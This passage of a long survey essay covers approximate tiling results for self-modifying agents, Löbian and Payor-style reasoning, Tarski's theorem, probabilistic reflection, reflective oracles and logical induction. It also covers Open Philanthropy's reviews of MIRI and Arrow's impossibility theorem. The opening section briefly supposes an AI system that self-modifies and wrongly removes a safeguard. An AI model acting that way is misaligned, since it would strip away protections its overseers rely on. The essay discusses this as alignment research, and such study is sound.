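*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to that work, requires Faith in Joint Argmax to hold only approximately. If the agent undervalues its unknown future choice by at most ε, self-modification can seem better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the proof uses the assumption only once and no later step magnifies the error. Mistakes about coordination and about the agent's own decision procedure add similar terms to this bound, so an agent whose mistakes are all small has at most a slight preference for modifying itself.

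The follow-up then argues that with learning, the average of these errors tends to zero over many rounds. It uses a kind of agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer described in 2023, which tests hypotheses that predict a given reward for a given action and stops relying on those that overestimate the reward. The result still needs assumptions about the environment, including that what the agent does after one observation gives no information about what it will do after another. A weaker condition, which the agent can check, is enough to prevent a lasting preference for self-modification, but then the agent may miss the best policy overall.

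The other option is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It then needs no assumption about how the values of different combinations are related. The agent can learn the value of an irreversible self-modification without carrying it out, by pretending that it has and behaving accordingly.

Replacing exact self-knowledge with learning makes the assumptions much more plausible, but it weakens the guarantee. An average error of zero in the long run still allows serious mistakes, even infinitely many if they become rare enough. The method also needs a situation that recurs endlessly with stable average rewards, but an AI system that wrongly removes a safeguard may not get to make that decision again. Demski and colleagues had already warned that a learning agent can't discover the full effects of a permanent change to itself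 in any finite time.

### Whether to continue with logic

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach, partly because the probabilistic theorems seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious than the logical ones. Demski also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents' behaviour better than searching for proofs does, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong, than require a logical proof of safety for every action.

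Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace the theorem with Payor's lemma. Under this lemma, if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. The proof needs no self-referring sentence. T proves φ → (□φ → φ), so it proves □φ → □(□φ → φ), and by the assumption it proves □φ → φ. It therefore also proves □(□φ → φ), and φ follows by the assumption again.

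Fallenstein and Soares argue for using formal logic to reason about successors because a successor's source code is a mathematical object, and an AI system that needs very high confidence in some property of that code will probably seek a proof. They agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. Even small risks add up over many modifications. If a system modified itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance each time of ruining its goals, the expected number of failures would be about a thousand.

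Probabilities could in principle meet that standard. One reader of Payor's post suggested requiring a proof that the risk at each generation is below a limit that shrinks quickly. If the limit started at one in a million and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below two in a million, however many generations followed. Payor accepts that realistic systems may need something like this, but asks why anyone should trust the probabilities assigned to the safety questions that matter. Payor also suspects that whatever works with probabilities can be made to work in logic, once researchers find the missing pieces.

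## Tarski's theorem, probabilistic truth and logical induction

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own theorems, but the theory still has a formula that singles them out. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic singles out the true sentences of arithmetic. His result also holds for any language that uses ordinary logic and can express claims about its own sentences.

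Suppose there were such a formula, True. For every sentence φ it would have to satisfy

True('φ') ↔ φ,

where 'φ' is the code number of φ. Gödel's technique provides a liar sentence λ that is equivalent to ¬True('λ'). Putting λ in place of φ gives True('λ') ↔ λ, and therefore True('λ') ↔ ¬True('λ'), which is a contradiction. Gödel's own sentence has "provable" where the liar has "true", and it causes no contradiction because a sentence can be true without having a proof.

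Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages, in which L₁ defines truth for L₀, L₂ defines it for L₁, and so on. The hierarchy is consistent, but no language in it can define truth for its own sentences. It also fits ordinary speech badly, because someone who says "everything she told you is true" would first have to work out which level she was speaking at.

### Kripke's theory and the strengthened liar

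In 1975 Saul Kripke kept a single truth predicate and dropped the requirement that every sentence be true or false. His construction assigns truth values in stages. Sentences that don't contain the truth predicate, such as "2 + 2 = 4", get their values in the usual way. At the next stage "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" becomes true, then the sentence that applies "is true" to that one, and so on. A compound sentence gets a value as soon as the values of its parts determine one, so "A or B" is true once A is, even if B never gets a value. Values never change once assigned, so the process, continued through the infinite ordinals, eventually reaches a stage after which no new values are added. At that stage φ and True('φ') either have the same value or both lack one. The liar sentence never gets a value, because its value would have to come from an earlier value of the same sentence.

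The strengthened liar is the sentence "this sentence is either false or has no truth value". If it is true, it must be false or lack a value. If it is false or lacks a value, it describes itself correctly, so it is true. Kripke's language avoids this contradiction only because it has no predicate for lacking a truth value, and adding one that works for every sentence restores the contradiction. Anyone who explains the theory wants to say that the liar is not true, and has to use a richer language to do so. Kripke admitted that his theory therefore does not entirely eliminate Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

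This is the standard example of a returning impossibility. A sentence about the new category, "no value", causes the same problem as the old sentence about "false". Kripke's theory is still valuable because it shows how much talk about truth is harmless.

### Probabilities in place of truth values

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried another way around Tarski's theorem in 2013. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their complaint that theories like Kripke's don't limit how many sentences lack a truth value, and that these include many sentences useful for self-reference. They proposed giving every sentence a probability and including a symbol P in the language for this assignment of probabilities.

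An assignment is coherent if it gives probability 1 to logical truths and to the axioms of some base theory, gives 0 to contradictions, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). It should also be right about itself. The reflection principle requires, for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The probabilistic liar λ is a sentence equivalent to P('λ') < 0.3. If P(λ) were below 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to "P('λ') < 0.3", and therefore to λ. If P(λ) were above 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to "P('λ') > 0.3", so λ would get probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, which leaves exactly 0.3. This value works because the intervals are open. The assignment must give probability 1 to P('λ') lying in each open interval around 0.3, such as the one from 0.2999 to 0.3001, but it can split its probability between the two sides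 of 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to P('λ') being below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or above, with any difference from 0.3 smaller than every positive rational number. Closed intervals would include the one that contains only 0.3. The assignment would then have to give probability 1 to P('λ') being exactly 0.3, which would make λ's probability 0.

The sentence closest to Tarski's liar, λ₁, is equivalent to P('λ₁') < 1. By the same reasoning, its probability is 1, so P('λ₁') < 1 is false, and so is λ₁. An assignment that satisfies the principle therefore gives probability 1 to at least one false sentence. It can describe its own probabilities to within any positive rational margin of error, and Tarski's theorem still holds.

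Christiano and colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such assignments exist. For each coherent assignment P, they define f(P) as the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every interval statement that is true of P. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P belongs to f(P) if these sets are non-empty and convex and membership is preserved under limits. The limit condition also depends on the intervals being open. If a sequence of assignments converges to one that gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, then the assignments in the sequence eventually do so as well. This can fail for a closed interval when the limiting probability is an endpoint.

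The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but gives no way to find one. No program can compute a coherent assignment for arithmetic to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, we could run it on each sentence until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with the provable ones in one and the refutable ones in the other, which logicians have proved no program can do.

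### Hopes and objections in 2013

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) announced the result as "a possible fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem and several of Gödel's limits. He described a week-long workshop in which the participants refuted one version of Christiano's idea after another, until one held up on the day after the workshop was due to end. He hoped the result would help with the Löbian obstacle, but said this needed a computable version and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself, neither of which he had.

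One reader soon noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial because it covered only sentences that don't mention P. A prime mark was missing, and the proof did establish the stronger claim. The same reader suspected that the result introduced a higher-level language without saying so, since nobody had shown that the base language could define P. Another reader thought the principle had no content because its arrow went only one way. Christiano answered that the contrapositive gives a converse, which is that if P('φ') has any chance of lying between a and b inclusive, then P(φ) does lie in that range. He accepted that the language could make no exact statements about P, and said that programmers never rely on exact comparisons of decimals either.

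A third objection was that an agent using the reflection principle can choose the worse of two actions. Let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so that G has probability 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth $9 on average. Action B pays $5. If the agent is certain it will choose B, it gives A probability zero, and the reflection principle does not constrain the probability of G conditional on A. The agent can consistently set that probability above one half, which makes A look worse than B, so it chooses B as it expected. A reader who had seen similar cases concluded that the principle was too weak to guide this kind of agent.

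A further limit resembles the strengthened liar. The assignment gives probability 1 to λ₁, and so to the equivalent statement P('λ₁') < 1. If the symbol P were coherent and satisfied the reflection principle, P('λ₁') < 1 would imply that "P('λ₁') < 1" has probability 1. λ₁ would then also have probability 1, which contradicts P('λ₁') < 1. The assignment must therefore give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle, although that claim is true. An agent that used this assignment would be reliable about its own probabilities in each particular case but certain that it was not reliable in general.

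Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, show how widespread the problem is. In their basic theory, everything provable has probability 1. The theory becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that when a sentence has probability 1, the statement that it does also has probability 1. The proof uses a sentence μ equivalent to "μ does not have probability 1". If μ had probability 1, the axiom would give its negation probability 1 too, so μ does not have probability 1. But this proves μ, so μ has probability 1. A popular principle about rational belief, that the probability of φ given that φ has probability a should be a, fails in a similar way. They also studied a stronger theory, in which the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. This theory is consistent,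 but it proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each number separately, that it does not. They consider that almost as bad as a contradiction.

Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Kripke's construction so that some sentences get only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

### Versions that a computer can approximate

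In 2015, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, answered the objection about definability. It gives an arithmetic formula that defines a coherent assignment satisfying the reflection principle for that same formula. A program can approximate the values by revising its guesses, and each guess eventually settles, though nobody can tell when.

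In this construction, the formula first searches for a proof, in the base theory, that the assignment does not behave in some particular way. If it finds one, it makes the assignment behave in exactly that way. A consistent theory therefore can't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour, which gives the fixed-point argument the freedom it needs. But the base theory can then prove almost nothing specific about the assignment, and proving things about it was the main reason for wanting a definition. One commenter did not see this as a problem, since an agent could learn about its probabilities by observing them, and thought the next step was a weaker reflection principle that an assignment could satisfy without ruling out that it does.

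Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, apply the same idea to programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where the program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p. A program can therefore query whether it will itself output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, without causing a contradiction. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

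In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve a problem outside logic, the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. A player who learns about opponents by Bayes's rule needs to give their real strategies some initial probability, but a strategy that predicts its opponents is usually more complicated than any strategy it can consider. With a reflective oracle, a large class of strategies can include the best responses to its own members. They also proved that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. The workaround did well by Lakatos's standard, though no real machine can have such an oracle.

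### Logical induction

Later in 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, which drops the requirement that probabilities be coherent at every moment. Their algorithm runs indefinitely and revises its probabilities each day while a separate program lists more and more theorems. Each day's probabilities can be computable because only their limit has to be coherent.

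The definition treats the probability of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), as the market price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A trader is a strategy, computable in polynomial time, whose purchases vary continuously with the prices. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

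Many good properties follow from this one condition. Suppose shares in "the nth decimal digit of π is a 7" kept selling for more than 11 cents as n grew. If no fast method predicts these digits, a trader could make unlimited profit by selling the shares, so the price must approach 10 cents. Likewise, if a program always outputs an even number, the price of "the nth output is even" approaches $1 as n grows, even if proving each case takes far longer than n days.

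To build an inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the traders, cap each one's losses, and combine them into a single trader. Since its purchases depend continuously on the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which it can't profit whatever turns out to be true. This time a program can approximate these prices well enough by exhaustive search, though much too slowly for practical use. Continuity plays the role that open intervals played in 2013. No trader can buy at every price below 30 cents and abruptly stop at 30, so if the nth liar sentence is "my price on day n is below 30 cents", its price approaches 30 cents as n grows.

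The self-trust property compares today's prices with those of a later day m. Let Ind(Pₘ(φ) > p) be a softened test of whether the later price exceeds p, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the price goes from p to slightly more than p. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and let Eₙ be the expected value by the prices on day n. Then

Eₙ(1(φ) · Ind(Pₘ(φ) > p)) ≳ p · Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φ) > p)),

where ≳ means that any shortfall tends to zero as n grows, with φ, m and p allowed to change with n in a computable way. Roughly, given that the later price will be above p, today's probability for φ is at least p. The inductor can defer to its later conclusions without having worked them out, which a theory can't do for its own proofs. The exact version of this principle is the one that Cieśliński and colleagues found inconsistent, and the softened test makes it safe.

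### What is missing for tiling

An agent can trust its future beliefs without trusting its future actions. Researchers have proved a tiling theorem for an agent that chooses between two actions using a logical inductor's expectations. For any fixed k, such an agent in the long run sees no benefit in handing its next k choices to another program. But the theorem assumes that the agent's estimates stay accurate even after a series of choices it would not have made, and the inductor gets no evidence about actions the agent never takes.

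The theorem also covers only rival programs that the agent can simulate in full, so it doesn't apply to the original problem of a successor at least as clever as the agent. k can't grow with time, because each further step requires another approximate equality, and nothing guarantees that all of them hold soon enough. The set-up treats the payoff as a fixed function of the actions, which excludes cases like the coin-tossing predictor in the previous section. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed reasoning about oneself among the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on.

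### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Outsiders assessed this research in unusual detail in 2016, when the grant maker Open Philanthropy was considering how much to give MIRI. MIRI chose five recent results for review. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to settle, and one was about a proof system that reasons about itself. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and four of Open Philanthropy's advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Logical induction was one of the five results, but it was confidential and had not been written up, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation.

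*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the comments. The reviewers liked Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's work on HOL, a logic that proof-checking software uses. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of self-trust like the one in the previous section, with n levels that rest on n assumptions about very large sets. The external reviewer called the work an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself.

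The reviewers thought less of two papers on logical uncertainty. "Inductive Coherence" presents a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between statements before anyone has proved those relations. One professor objected that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time and that a user who stops early can't tell how close the current figure is to the final one. An adviser added that a system could satisfy the definition and still be certain of something false today, as long as it corrected the error later. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" presents a method for predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof and thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a problem that arises from the lack of it. Another thought a competent graduate student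 could derive the main results in a day or two.

Open Philanthropy described the reviewed work as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. It gave MIRI $500,000, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for funding MIRI at all included doubts about its own assessment, the small number of people working on AI risk, MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

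In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares of MIRI called most of the criticisms reasonable and agreed that neither paper was compelling alone, but replied that the two had led directly to logical induction. One paper's method respected logical relations and the other's learned statistical patterns. Surprisingly, the simple versions could not be combined, and the attempt to combine them produced logical induction's market. Soares also said that Taylor had since filled the gaps in the proof, and that doubly exponential time was progress because earlier ideal methods weren't computable at all. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

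A year later Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Most of the advisers' opinions were still unfavorable, but Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several others in the field. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, citing much the same advantages and drawbacks.

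### How the judgements have held up

The reviewers' verdicts on the two weaker papers still look right, and Soares accepted much of their criticism at the time. But the prediction that this line of work would not be productive was proved wrong almost immediately. The reviewers considered each paper separately, which made it hard to notice a result that depended on combining two of them. Logical induction also proved useful later, because the recent work on tiling relies on agents that test hypotheses about their own rewards, and those agents were developed from it.

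One adviser had expected that reasoners who use probabilities would not face a serious form of the Löbian obstacle. The self-trust property supports this for beliefs, but the evidence for actions is mixed because the tiling theorems still need strong assumptions. The finite-time objection applies to logical induction as much as to the earlier papers, since the definition allows absurd prices on any particular day.

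The sceptics have so far been more accurate about relevance to AI. Half of the 20 years have passed, deep learning has produced all the leading systems, and none of their developers has described using a logical inductor to build or check one. Soares never expected practical systems to be based on logic, but he hoped that theory would steer the field towards systems whose reasoning people could understand in a principled way. That has not happened, but such an understanding may still prove necessary.

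## Arrow's theorem and the search for a fair way to combine rankings

Logicians have worked round the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski mostly by asking for less: a weaker theory, a narrower kind of trust, or probabilities in place of truth. Economists and voting theorists have tried giving up almost every condition in Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which makes it possible to compare what the different concessions cost. Arrow proved the theorem as a graduate student and published it in 1951. It is about rules that take each person's ranking of some options and produce one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet five conditions:

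- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

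No rule for combining a finite group's rankings meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting on each pair of options fails only the social ordering condition, while a points count fails only independence.

### Why the conditions conflict

Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, relies on a short argument about voters who can swing a result. Leaving ties aside, a voter can swing a pair of options if, for some way the others might rank that pair, changing this voter's preference changes the group's. Every pair has such a voter. Suppose everyone prefers B to A, so the group does too, and voters then switch one at a time until everyone prefers A to B. The group's preference must change at some point, and the voter who switched then can swing the pair.

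Now suppose that voter 1 can swing A and B, and voter 2 can swing B and C. We can choose the other voters' rankings so that both swings are possible. Voter 1 can swap A and B while leaving C at one end, for example by moving between ABC and BAC. Voter 2 can swap B and C while leaving A at one end. Nobody's preference between A and C changes, so by independence the group's doesn't either. But one combination of choices makes the group prefer A to B and B to C, so it must prefer A to C. The opposite combination makes it prefer C to B and B to A, so it must prefer C to A, which is a contradiction.

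Two pairs that share an option must therefore have the same swing voter, so a single voter can swing every pair and nobody else can swing any. The group's ranking depends on that voter alone, and by the Pareto condition it agrees with that voter's ranking, so the voter is a dictator.

Saari blames independence, because it makes a rule ignore the fact that each voter has a consistent ranking. In Condorcet's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Three voters with cyclic preferences would produce the same totals if two preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third had the reverse cycle. For these voters a cycle is the right result, since two of the three want it. A rule that takes one pair at a time and ignores who cast which vote cannot distinguish the two groups. Saari concludes that the theorem is harmless and that rational voters should use a procedure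 designed for rational voters. His argument explains well where the information is lost, but it doesn't settle how a rule should use that information once independence is dropped.

### Letting the group be less consistent

Arrow eventually defended social ordering by arguing that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the order in which it considers the options. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that meeting this condition doesn't require a full ranking, because transitive strict preference is enough even if indifference isn't transitive. For example, in a long row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, a person may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the first cup to the last.

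Amartya Sen had found in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions are compatible with this weaker demand. Under Sen's rule, the group strictly prefers x to y if nobody prefers y to x and at least one person prefers x. If two people have opposite preferences between x and y, the group is indifferent between them. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) gives an example with the rankings xyz, yxz and xzy. The group prefers x to z, because everyone does, but it is indifferent between x and y and between y and z.

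In a paper written in the academic year 1969–70 but not published until 2014, Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way whenever they all agree, and each of whom can veto any strict preference that goes against their own. Gibbard called this "a terrible way to govern a large group". A small oligarchy can ignore everyone else, and a large one will seldom agree on anything. Sen's rule makes everyone an oligarch, so a single objector can stop the group from preferring one option to another.

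John Weymark proved a similar theorem in 1984 by keeping full transitivity and letting the group leave some options unranked. There is still an oligarchy, but when its members disagree about two options, the group leaves them unranked instead of tied. If the group's preference must be fully transitive and cover every pair of options, the oligarchy shrinks to one person, the dictator in Arrow's theorem.

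Duddy and Piggins try to soften the vetoes by letting group preference come in degrees. Under their proportional rule, if two people in three prefer x to y, then "the group prefers x to y" is true to degree 2/3. A single objector can stop the degree from reaching 1 but can't bring it down to 0. Whether such weak vetoes are possible depends on what transitivity means for statements that are only partly true. If "x is better than z" must be true to some degree whenever "x is better than y" and "y is better than z" both are, full vetoes return. Without that requirement, the proportional rule is acceptable, but the group still needs a way to turn degrees into a decision.

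An even weaker demand is that strict group preference never form a cycle. This is enough to make a choice, because there is always some option to which the group strictly prefers no other. *Escaping Arrow's theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2024) reports a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about such rules. Suppose the rule satisfies independence, treats all options alike, and never counts extra support against an option. If the voters are divided into coalitions, and there are no more coalitions than options, then at least one coalition has a veto. When there are at least as many options as voters, each coalition can consist of one person, so some individual has a veto.

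To see why, suppose three coalitions rank three options BCA, CAB and ABC, and no coalition has a veto. Only the first coalition opposes A against B, only the second opposes B against C, and only the third opposes C against A. Since no coalition can block a preference that the other two share, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The same pattern works for any number of coalitions. Later theorems use other weak conditions in place of the assumptions about treating options alike and counting extra support, and they still imply vetoes.

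When voters greatly outnumber options, this result is much less alarming than Gibbard's, because the coalition with a veto may be large. With m options, a group can avoid cycles by requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the votes for one option to beat another. Fewer than 1/m of the voters then oppose each step of a cycle, and a cycle has at most m steps. At least one voter would therefore have to support every step, which no consistent voter can do. John Ferejohn and David Grether showed in 1974 that any lower threshold allows cycles. Three options require a majority of more than two thirds, and ten require more than 90%, so in most elections with ten candidates no candidate would beat any other.

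### Relying on people to have similar preferences

Arrow pointed out that a rule doesn't always have to handle every combination of rankings. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, nobody will prefer a smaller slice, so the rule doesn't have to handle that preference. A domain restriction of this kind can make majority voting work.

The best-known restriction is single-peakedness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa Bear likes hot porridge best, then warm, then cold. Mama Bear's ranking is the reverse. Baby Bear likes warm porridge best, then hot, then cold. When the options are arranged by temperature, each bear has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Warm porridge beats hot with the votes of Mama and Baby, and beats cold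 with the votes of Papa and Baby. Hot beats cold, so the group's ranking matches Baby Bear's.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a ranking when there is an odd number of voters and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The median voter's favourite comes top. It beats any hotter option because the median voter and everyone with a colder favourite prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to colder options.

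With an even number of voters, the result can fail. Suppose one voter ranks the options CAB and another ranks them BCA. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. The two voters tie on A against B and on B against C, so A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, but both voters prefer C to A. In 1980 Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the total odd. Someone has to decide the phantom's preferences before the vote.

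A more serious failure occurs when a voter's preferences have two peaks. Suppose Baby Bear's second choice is cold porridge instead of hot, which is still single-peaked, and Mama Bear decides that porridge should be either properly cold or properly hot. Although only Mama Bear's preferences have two peaks, the rankings are now hot-warm-cold, warm-cold-hot and cold-hot-warm, which is Condorcet's cycle again.

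Restricting the inputs can also change what the other conditions mean. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Zelig sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whichever colleague is closest to him, so he is always on the winning side of a majority vote. This makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows others and the vote is democratic. The definition fits its name better when people's preferences can vary freely, since a dictator must then win even when everyone else disagrees.

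Discussion before a vote might make preferences more alike in the way Black's theorem needs. People only have to agree on what they disagree about, as the bears agree that the issue is temperature. David Miller suggested this in 1992, and Christian List and John Dryzek argued in 2003 that discussion could help even without making everyone's preferences single-peaked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and colleagues presented empirical evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes makes preferences more alike in this way.

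Preferences are sometimes single-peaked, which explains why cycles may be rarer than Condorcet's example suggests, but a constitution can't rely on this alone. As Holliday and Kelley point out, no democracy can have a rule that rejects all the ballots and declares no result whenever the votes fail a mathematical test. A group that relies on single-peaked preferences still needs a procedure for when they don't occur, and Arrow's theorem applies to that procedure.

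### Asking for more than a ranking

The rules in Arrow's theorem use only rankings, but voters could instead grade each option, for example as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. With an odd number of voters, the group can rank the options by their median grades. This method always gives a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It also satisfies independence in the sense that the group's preference between A and B depends only on their grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more refined version, majority judgment. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that grading "changes the nature of voting" and that the theorem did not cover it.

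The method depends on people meaning the same thing by the same grade. Suppose three voters give these grades:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Excellent | Good |
| Voter 2 | Poor | Terrible |
| Voter 3 | Acceptable | Excellent |

The median grade is "acceptable" for A and "good" for B, so B wins, although two of the three voters prefer A. But voter 2 may be a harsh grader. If a more generous person with the same opinions had graded A "excellent" and B "good", those would be the medians, and A would win.

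Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that changing how grades are combined can't solve this problem. If people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely, a set of grades contains no more information than the rankings behind it, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Balinski and Laraki require a "common language" of grades, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they never define it precisely. Unless voters can be shown to share one, grading replaces Arrow's problem with the question of whether they mean the same thing by the same grade.

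In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework to let people report utilities, which measure how strongly they prefer one option to another, and proved that the impossibility remains unless utilities can also be compared between people. Suppose Ann gets utility 10 from x and 0 from y, while Bob gets 0 from x and 6 from y. The totals favour x by 10 to 6. If nothing connects Bob's scale to Ann's, doubling Bob's numbers doesn't change what they express about him, but the totals then favour y by 12 to 10. A rule whose result doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice of scale can't use the extra information.

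If comparisons between people are possible, several rules become available. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's utility, which requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. John Rawls's difference principle favours the option that is best for whoever is worst off, which requires comparing how well off people are. Arrow rejected such comparisons as meaningless, but many welfare economists have accepted them in order to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

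The new assumption is easier to justify in some settings than in others. Parents deciding which child needs help more and doctors deciding whom to treat first make rough comparisons of this kind. In an election, no one can check whether one voter's 10 means the same as another's. Holliday and Kelley also question whether the votes of people with stronger feelings should count for more.

### Letting other options matter

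Most voting theorists keep rankings and give up independence. The Borda count, a points system that Ramon Llull had already proposed in the 13th century, violates independence. With four candidates, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to their second, two to their third and one to their last. Suppose one voter has the ranking ABCD and two have BACD. A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and B gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so B is ahead. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, making the ranking ACDB, B's total falls to 9 and A is ahead, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B. A voter whose true ranking is ABCD could therefore help A win by reporting ACDB.

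The case for independence of irrelevant alternatives is weaker than its fame suggests. Arrow's main example was a candidate who dies after the vote. He argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But the condition concerns changes in people's preferences over a fixed list of options, and in this example only the list changes. Gerry Mackie adds that "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, the condition would forbid a rule from using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

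Independence can also rule out considerations of fairness. In an example by Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. This division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires knowing how Ann and Bob compare the actual division with one in which they swap baskets. But if the question is whether to move an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann, the swapped division is an "irrelevant alternative", and a rule that satisfies independence must ignore it.

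But weakening independence slightly doesn't help, as Coban and Sanver explain in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence*. Blau considered rules whose ranking of any three options depends only on people's preferences among those three. In 1971 he proved that if there are more than three options, this apparently weaker condition implies Arrow's original one. The same is true for sets of any larger size that leave out at least one option.

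Nicholas Baigent tried a different weakening in 1987, under which two sets of ballots that agree about x and y must never produce opposite strict preferences between x and y, but one may produce a strict preference where the other produces a tie. He found that the rule must still have a "weak dictator", someone whose strict preferences the group ranking never reverses. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly later corrected the theorem's minimum number of options from three to four.

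Coban and Sanver show that a weak dictator is no longer inevitable if one also relaxes the Pareto condition, so that a unanimous preference for x over y guarantees only that the group ranks x at least as high as y. One can then take majority votes on every pair and treat all the options in a cycle as tied. The result is always a ranking, and the rule treats all voters and all options alike. But suppose three voters have the rankings BCDA, CDAB and ABCD. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so all four options tie, although everyone prefers C to D. This can't happen with three options and an odd number of voters, because if everyone prefers A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C, and there is no cycle. This is why Baigent's theorem needs a fourth option. Coban and Sanver admit that their approach avoids a weak dictator by forcing the group to be indifferent.

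### The Advantage-Standard model

Holliday and Kelley also weaken two conditions at once, but they keep the Pareto condition. They start by comparing two elections. The voters' rankings are ABC, BAC and ABC in the first, and ABC, BCA and CAB in the second. Each voter ranks A and B the same way in both elections, so independence requires the group's ranking of A and B to be the same in both too. Yet A should clearly beat B in the first election, while the second is Condorcet's cycle, in which no candidate has a better claim than the others.

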